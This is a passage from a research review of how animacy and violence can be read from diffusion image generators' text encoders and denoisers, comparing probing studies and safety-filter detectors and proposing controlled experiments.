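Experiments on photographs give the denoiser a better chance to show what it has learned. Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, added noise to photographs of 1,854 objects and passed them through the U-Net without any text. They then compared its activations with 4.7 million human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. For the model, the odd one out is the picture left over after pairing the two with the most similar activations. Chance is 33.3%, and people disagree so often that no model could score above about 67%:

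| Model | Best U-Net block, no text | Embedding of the object's name |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.3% | 44.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 43.3% | 48.5% |
| Stable Diffusion Turbo | 45.5% | 48.5% |

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the U-Net groups pictures of objects about as well as the text encoder groups their names. The U-Net had no text to decode, so it must have learned something about kinds of objects on its own. In the other two models, the text encoder does better. None of these scores is impressive, and the U-Nets do about as well as image networks trained on the far smaller ImageNet collection.

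Adding a prompt naming the object helped most when the photograph was very noisy. The text may therefore supply most of the information about the kind of object early in generation, while later the denoiser can also get this information from the half-formed picture.

Linhardt and colleagues got their best results from the second block of the expanding path rather than the bottleneck. They also predicted 45 dimensions of human similarity judgements from each block, and most of these, apart from colours, were easiest to read in that same block. Braunstein and colleagues probed only the bottleneck and the output, so they may have missed the part of the U-Net where the kind of object is easiest to read. Zhang and colleagues cite REPA, a study which found that information about a picture's content was most readable in the intermediate layers of diffusion transformers.

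In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Clark and Jaini (2023) tested whole models instead of activations. They added noise to a picture, had the model remove it under different descriptions, and chose the description that gave the most accurate result. Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen classified pictures about as well as CLIP did. They also matched attributes to the right objects, which CLIP could not do. The denoiser may not be doing this matching, however. Stable Diffusion receives a vector for each token, and these vectors may already encode which attribute belongs to which object, while CLIP classifies with a single vector for the whole text.

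The denoiser also determines things that a noun leaves open, such as where a bear stands and how far away the trees are. Chen and colleagues could read depth and the outline of the main object from it early in generation, and Tinaz and colleagues could roughly predict the layout from the first step. "Visual decoder" is therefore a fair description of what happens to the information in a single noun, but too narrow for the network as a whole.

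### Other evidence on animacy

No published study appears to have found a general animacy feature in an image generator with a sparse autoencoder. The closest features are narrower. Olson and colleagues found a "bird" feature in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and Surkov and colleagues found sloth and animal-hair features in SDXL Turbo. The closest result from attention studies is Park and colleagues' "Animals" heads, which help to outline animals, but nobody has reported how these heads respond to a set of animal-shaped objects. Interventions have so far targeted particular animals. Mazur and colleagues, for example, removed cats and tried to turn dogs into cats. These edits don't show whether the model has a single direction for all animals.

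Researchers have used gradient methods to trace animacy in language models, but apparently not in image generators. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", which should continue with a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which should continue with a thing or an event. With a version of integrated gradients, they ranked the connections inside four models by how much they contributed to the preference for the appropriate kind of continuation. Keeping 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B, or 7% to 13% in the other three models, recovered at least 85% of the effect. Removing the top 20 connections nearly eliminated the effect.

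These connections only partly generalised. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the candidate answers, the selected connections gave the right answer in 5% to 52% of cases, compared with 84% to 94% for the complete models. The study also defines animacy narrowly, as people versus inanimate causes, and uses only sentences that the models already handled correctly. Even with causal tests, an apparent animacy mechanism may be specific to one task. A probe trained on one set of prompts could have the same limitation.

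There is little evidence from newer image generators. Braunstein and colleagues studied only the original Stable Diffusion, and apparently nobody has repeated the study on a generator with T5 or a vision-language model as its text encoder. Oneata and colleagues found that language models trained without images were only slightly worse than the best image encoders at representing object attributes. Animacy is therefore probably readable from the newer text encoders too, but this finding is not evidence about their denoisers. *Diffusion Lens* (2024) generates pictures from every fourth layer of a text encoder, including DeepFloyd's T5-XXL, and could show at which layer "snake" starts to produce an animal.

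There is good evidence that attributes typical of animals can be read from both Stable Diffusion's text embedding and its denoiser. This evidence doesn't separate being alive from looking like an animal, and no experiment has tested whether the denoiser uses a general animacy direction when generating images.

### A stronger test

A researcher could learn more from the existing recordings before generating new pictures. The first step would be to average the predictions for each noun and report *R*² separately for "Is it alive?" and "Is it an animal?" The researcher could also use the survey's nouns to test whether the "alive" probe is detecting movement instead of life. If a probe trained only on animals and household objects gives cars higher scores than trees, which are alive but don't move around, it is probably detecting movement.

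To measure what the denoiser contributes, the researcher needs human labels for the finished pictures, comparisons only between pictures from the same prompt, and prompts that leave animacy open, such as "a creature or a statue in a garden". Pictures from the same prompt share a text embedding, so a probe on the embedding gives them all the same score and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. If a probe on the denoiser does better on held-out prompts, the extra information must come from the starting noise or from how the denoiser processed it. A probe on the raw noise would help distinguish these two sources.

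The recordings should include the second block of the expanding path, and the pictures should include objects that look like animals, such as cow-shaped mugs. Running the same prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a recent model such as Qwen-Image would show whether the result depends on CLIP. If the probe succeeds, the next step is to test its direction during generation.

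## How well threat-related content can be read

Most of the evidence on threat comes from safety filters, which are built to stop image generators from producing pictures that break a content policy. Their results show that something related to violence can be read early in a generation. It is less clear that this signal represents threat, because the filters learn a policy's categories and can succeed on some test sets by recognising words or writing style.

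### A violence detector inside the denoiser

The most informative filter is Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), the linear probe used as the detector in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, which reports violence and nudity separately. CSTI takes the difference between one denoiser block's conditional and unconditional activations at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, and records the mean and root mean square (RMS) of each entry.

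The mean hides changes that cancel out across the picture, and the RMS doesn't show whether an entry rose or fell. An entry that rises by 2 in half the picture and falls by 2 in the other half has a mean of 0 and an RMS of 2, while one that rises by 2 everywhere has a mean and an RMS of 2. On average across violence and nudity, the mean alone caught 85.9% of unsafe prompts, the RMS alone caught 82.6%, and the two together caught 94.5%.

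This gives 7,680 numbers per generation for a U-Net bottleneck with 1,280 entries. The developers fitted a separate detector for each concept in each of five generators, using 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless examples. They limited overfitting by reducing the numbers to 128 principal components before fitting each logistic regression.

They compared detectors at the threshold where 5% of 300 harmless test prompts, or 15, set off a false alarm. These are the average shares of unsafe prompts caught:

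| Steps read | Violence | Nudity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| 5, 10 and 15 | 92.5% | 96.5% |

The 92.5% for violence is the average of results on two collections of test prompts. Ring-A-Bell contains adversarial prompts, which a program has optimised to get past safeguards, and I2P contains prompts gathered from online communities. Averaged over the five generators, CSTI caught 99.1% of the violent Ring-A-Bell prompts and 85.9% of the violent I2P prompts. The I2P figure is the better guide to how a detector would perform on prompts that people write.

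In Z-Image, a transformer generator, the violence detector caught 42.4% of prompts using activations from the first layer and 95.5% using those from layer 14. Both guidance passes start each step from the same latent image, so their image activations differ only where the text has influenced them, and at the first layer it has had little opportunity to do so. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the denoiser gradually recognizes a scene as violent.

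CSTI may therefore be detecting the prompt's content as it passes through the denoiser. Its labels describe prompts, and it is meant to catch a violent prompt whether or not the resulting image is violent. Testing whether the denoiser adds anything would require fitting the same logistic regression to the text embedding, using the same 400 examples. The paper instead compares CSTI with three existing prompt filters. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, none of these caught more than 55% of the violent Ring-A-Bell prompts or 21% of the violent I2P prompts. But the filters had different training data, so their low scores don't show that the embedding lacks the information.

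### Harmless prompts that sound violent

A detector that responds to words such as "blood" or "gun" will also stop requests for a blood donation poster or a museum display of old guns. The OVERT-mini benchmark measures such errors with harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones. After being adapted to 200 of these prompts, the CSTI detector wrongly flagged 5.3% of 1,600 others on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

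These are good results for difficult prompts, but they don't separate violence from nudity. The developers also don't report how many unsafe prompts the adapted detectors still caught. Any detector can reduce its false alarms by flagging fewer prompts, so the false-alarm rate is only informative alongside the detection rate.

Another result suggests that false-alarm rates depend heavily on which harmless prompts a researcher chooses. In normal use, CSTI sets its threshold from 200 harmless prompts so that at most 7.5% of similar prompts should trigger it. On the 300 harmless test prompts, the three-step detectors had an average false-alarm rate of 4.2%, while detectors that read only step 5, 10 or 15 averaged 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4%. The 7.5% limit holds only if the test prompts resemble those used to set the threshold, so the two sets probably differed in some way that the single-step detectors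 picked up.

### What an alarm means when violence is rare

A test set in which half the prompts are violent makes a detector look more useful than it would be on ordinary requests. Suppose 1% of 10,000 prompts are violent, and a detector flags 92.5% of the violent prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. On average, it would correctly flag 92.5 violent prompts and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 16% of its alarms would be correct.

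In general, if a share *π* of prompts are violent, the detector catches a share *d* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest:

share of alarms that are correct = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

With *d* fixed at 92.5%, the result depends strongly on the other two numbers:

| Violent prompts | Alarms correct, 5% false-alarm rate | Alarms correct, 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
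| 1% | 16% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

At a base rate of 1%, raising detection from 92.5% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are correct only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would triple that share. But 300 harmless prompts are too few to establish a rate that low, because three false alarms among them would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.9%.

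The base rate matters to a researcher who uses a detector to collect violent pictures from ordinary prompts. At a base rate of 1%, about five in six of the pictures collected would come from harmless prompts. The base rate doesn't affect AUROC or change what the activations contain.

### Detectors at other stages

Other filters read the text embedding before generation starts, or the latent image partway through. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, classify the vector at the end of the prompt, where CLIP's text encoder gathers information from all the other tokens. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, turn the latent image into a rough picture and classify that. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, combine a classifier for the text embedding with another for the latent image. Their headline results cover different content:

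| Detector | What it reads | Content covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSTI | Difference between guidance passes, steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 | Violence | 92.5% caught, 5% false alarms |
| SafeGuider | Last text vector | Violence and five other non-sexual themes | 98.6% caught on I2P, 0.15% to 0.70% false alarms |
| InGuard, prompt classifier | Average text vector | Gore, except that false alarms cover all categories | 89% to 98% caught, 3.8% to 6.6% false alarms |
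| FlowGuard | Rough picture at step 20 of 50 | All unsafe content together | F1 of 0.74 to 0.90 |
| InGuard, latent classifier | Estimate of the final latent image, about halfway | Pornography, gore and protected characters, averaged | F1 0.3 to 1.7 points below the same check on the finished picture |

The table can't be used to rank the detectors, because each row uses different prompts and a different meaning of "unsafe". SafeGuider's result weakens the case that CSTI needs the denoiser. SafeGuider's small neural network missed only 1.4% of I2P's non-sexual prompts using one text vector, so the embedding already contains much of what separates these prompts from harmless ones.

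FlowGuard approximates the VAE decoder instead of running it at every step. It multiplies the latent image by a fixed matrix and adds an offset, which gives a blurry picture of 128 × 128 pixels. Yang and colleagues found that 100 pairs of latent images and decoded pictures were enough to fit this conversion. They fit a new conversion for each generator but use the same classifier for all of them. The classifier caught 88% to 94% of unsafe pictures on five generators from its training set, and 65% to 87% on four others.

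FlowGuard's F1 scores also depend on how common unsafe pictures are in the test set. On Stable Diffusion 3, about half the test pictures were unsafe, and 92% of FlowGuard's alarms were correct. Its reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that it flagged about 8% of the safe pictures from that generator, and up to 28% of those from the others. If only 1% of pictures were unsafe, about 10% of its alarms on Stable Diffusion 3 would be correct.

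The comparison with other classifiers is also unreliable. For two generators, the results table lists one of the other classifiers with a precision of about 2% or less and a recall of 100%. This is impossible when roughly half the pictures are unsafe, because a classifier that catches every unsafe picture would have a precision of about 50% even if it flagged all the safe ones too.

InGuard's latent classifier works from a prediction of the final latent image. The generators in that study predict a velocity, so the estimate needs no extra pass:

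estimated final latent = current latent + (1 − *t*) × velocity

The time *t* runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished latent image. If one entry of the latent is 1.0 at *t* = 0.4 and its predicted velocity is 2.0, its estimated final value is 1.0 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 2.2. The classifier processes these estimates with an image network of 88.6 million parameters. Its success shows that the information is present halfway through generation, but a linear probe might not extract it.

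Both latent classifiers examine an unfinished picture and can show when unsafe content becomes visible, whereas CSTI reads the denoiser's activations. None of these methods tests whether changing an activation makes the picture less violent, so their scores don't show whether the denoiser uses the information they detect.

### Reading the topic or the style

SafeGuider's very low error rates may partly reflect the sources of its prompts. Its harmless training prompts were image captions from the Conceptual Captions dataset, and its unsafe ones came from two collections of attacks. One unsafe example from Qi and colleagues describes a couple posing in a dark studio and ends by naming an artist and the website ArtStation. Plain captions such as "A lady flying a kite during the day in a park" rarely end that way. A classifier could separate many of these prompts by detecting words typical of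 image-generator prompts.

The tests on new datasets have the same confound. Qi and colleagues replaced the unsafe prompts with I2P and other attack collections, but they took the new harmless prompts from COCO, which also consists of captions. A classifier that had learned to tell captions from other prompts would still do well. A fairer test would include harmless prompts such as "a castle at dawn, digital illustration, trending on ArtStation", which are written in the same style as the unsafe ones.

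The InGuard benchmark controls for style better. A vision-language model wrote both its gory and its ordinary harmless prompts from real pictures, and all prompts from the same picture were kept together when the data was split for training and testing. Wang and colleagues report that their prompt classifier assigned the correct gore level, out of six, to between 95.2% and 95.8% of prompts. About 79% of the test prompts weren't gory, so a classifier could score fairly high by rarely predicting gore, but this one didn't, since its recall on gory pictures was 89% to 98%.

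A prompt classifier can still succeed by recognising topic words. The researcher can test for this with pairs of prompts that share those words, such as "a chef holding a knife beside a sleeping cat" and "a burglar holding a knife beside a sleeping man". The researcher can also fit a classifier to word counts. If that classifier does as well as the probe on the embedding, the test set can't show that the embedding represents anything beyond vocabulary.

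InGuard also directly measures how often prompts and pictures disagree. Depending on the generator, 72% to 91% of gory prompts produced a gory picture. The prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of the prompts that produced a safe picture without the guard. Some of these prompts must have asked for something that the generator didn't draw. Others disagree with their pictures only because the study uses stricter rules for prompts than for pictures. A prompt about a stabbing counts as unsafe even if it doesn't mention blood, while a picture of the same stabbing counts as safe if it shows no blood.

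### Removing unsafe concepts

Removing a concept during generation could provide the causal evidence that detectors lack. SAeUron and Concept Steerers both use sparse autoencoders to remove concepts. A removal rate isn't comparable with a detection rate, because it measures how often an edit makes an unsafe picture safe, and an edit can do that by damaging the picture. Showing that a "violence" feature controls violence would require tests on violent prompts specifically, with the same controls as any other intervention.

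SafeGuider and InGuard also try to make generated images safe, but without an SAE. SafeGuider searches for words to delete from an unsafe prompt while keeping its embedding as close as possible to the original. According to an automatic classifier, this removed 93% to 96% of non-sexual harmful content. Since the deleted words never reach the denoiser, this result can't show how the denoiser represents violence.

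InGuard's editor changes the vectors of the words in a prompt but not the words themselves. For gore, it encodes 11 terms in English and Chinese, including "blood", "corpse" and "torture", and treats their embeddings as directions to remove. It scores each word of the prompt by how the whole prompt's embedding changes when that word is replaced. It then projects the vectors of the highest-scoring words away from the gore directions, and does the same to the other words more weakly. This is the same projection used to test whether a model depends on a direction, applied to several directions at once.

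The edit turned 30% to 68% of unsafe pictures into safe ones, depending on the generator. It also altered 1.2% to 7.5% of the harmless pictures whose prompts the classifier had flagged. These figures combine gore with pornography and protected characters, and the study has no control with random directions. They show that the embedding directions can affect unsafe content in general, but not how well the gore directions work alone.

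### Policy violence, danger and fear

Content policies divide pictures differently from a definition based on danger. InGuard's image rules count any visible blood as gore, along with corpses, skeletons and zombies. An assault without visible blood goes into a separate violence category, which the evaluation treats as safe. Applied to a few pictures, the rules give these results:

| Picture | Shows danger to a person or viewer? | Label under InGuard's rules |
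|---|---|---|
| One man attacks another with a knife, no blood visible | Yes | Safe |
| A cobra about to strike | Yes | Safe |
| A skeleton in a museum | No | Unsafe |
| A child with a nosebleed | Hardly | Unsafe |

A detector could follow these rules perfectly and still misjudge the danger in all four cases. The six prompt levels don't rank danger either. Level 1 covers fighting without described harm, and level 3 covers a dark atmosphere or a dangerous object that nobody is using. Since levels 2 to 5 count as gore risk, a gloomy room can count as riskier than a fight. A probe trained on the levels as ratings would learn an order that few people would recognise as a ranking of threat.

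CSTI's violence category is closer to danger than InGuard's gore category, but "violence" doesn't cover dangers such as a cliff edge or an approaching flood. SafeGuider's non-sexual category is broader still. It includes hate speech, harassment and illegal activity, so its 98.6% detection rate is very little evidence of how well predators or weapons can be detected.

Researchers can study fear in viewers by trying to predict their brain responses to pictures. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, used brain scans of 20 people watching *500 Days of Summer*. They passed frames of the film through EmoNet, an image classifier trained to sort scenes into 20 emotion categories, and recorded the 4,096 activations in its second-to-last layer. For each viewer, they fitted a linear model to predict amygdala activity from these activations.

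The predictions were better than chance but weak, with an average correlation with measured activity of about 0.05 in the amygdala, compared with 0.22 in the early visual cortex. Jang and Kragel then gave the models two sets of photographs that other people had rated for pleasantness and arousal. Predicted amygdala responses generally increased with pleasantness and had no clear relationship with arousal, but among the unpleasant pictures, the most unpleasant had the strongest predicted responses. A high predicted response could therefore come from a very pleasant picture or a very unpleasant one. The amount of fine visual detail predicted the response about as consistently as pleasantness did.

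The study also used an older image generator, trained on ImageNet, but only to supply pictures. All the activations the researchers read came from EmoNet. An algorithm searched for generator inputs whose pictures would produce the strongest predicted amygdala response. Jang and Kragel tested those pictures on their models instead of showing them to people in a scanner.

Jang and Kragel point out that the film may have evoked little acute fear, so it was a poor source of examples for a model of threat. Their method could predict the emotional effect of a generator's pictures, but those predictions wouldn't be labels for danger. Ratings of how dangerous each picture looks would be more direct and easier to interpret.

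### Crossing violence with animacy

Neither Jang and Kragel nor the CSTI, SafeGuider, FlowGuard and InGuard papers report a test that crosses threat with animacy. Violent scenes usually contain people, as attackers or victims, so a violence detector may depend partly on the presence of people or on their poses. The published scores can't show how much, because they aren't broken down by whether the violent and harmless prompts include anything animate.

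The existing CSTI detectors would make this easy to test. A researcher could give the violence detector prompts from the four groups of the crossed set, with snakes, rabbits, guns and spoons among the nouns, and compare its scores:

- If it reads danger in general, snakes should score above rabbits, and guns above spoons.
- If it reads violent topics, guns may score high while snakes score about the same as rabbits.
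- If it reads animacy, snakes and rabbits should both score above guns and spoons.

Two further groups of prompts, people fighting and people hugging, would test whether the detector works on prompts of this length and style. Low scores for snakes would be evidence against calling CSTI's direction a threat direction, but not against using CSTI as a violence filter, since a snake on a path isn't violent.

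With 20 nouns in each of the four main groups and 10 starting noises per noun, the test needs 800 generations. CSTI needs only the first 15 steps of each one, so every generation can stop there. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the developers measured 0.79 seconds per shortened generation on a consumer graphics card, so the whole test would take about 11 minutes.

This test would still take its labels from the prompt. To find out whether the denoiser represents danger in the picture itself, the researcher can adapt the same-prompt comparison proposed for animacy, using human ratings of danger as the labels. For example, given the prompt "a man holding something in an alley", the model may draw an umbrella from one starting noise and a knife from another.
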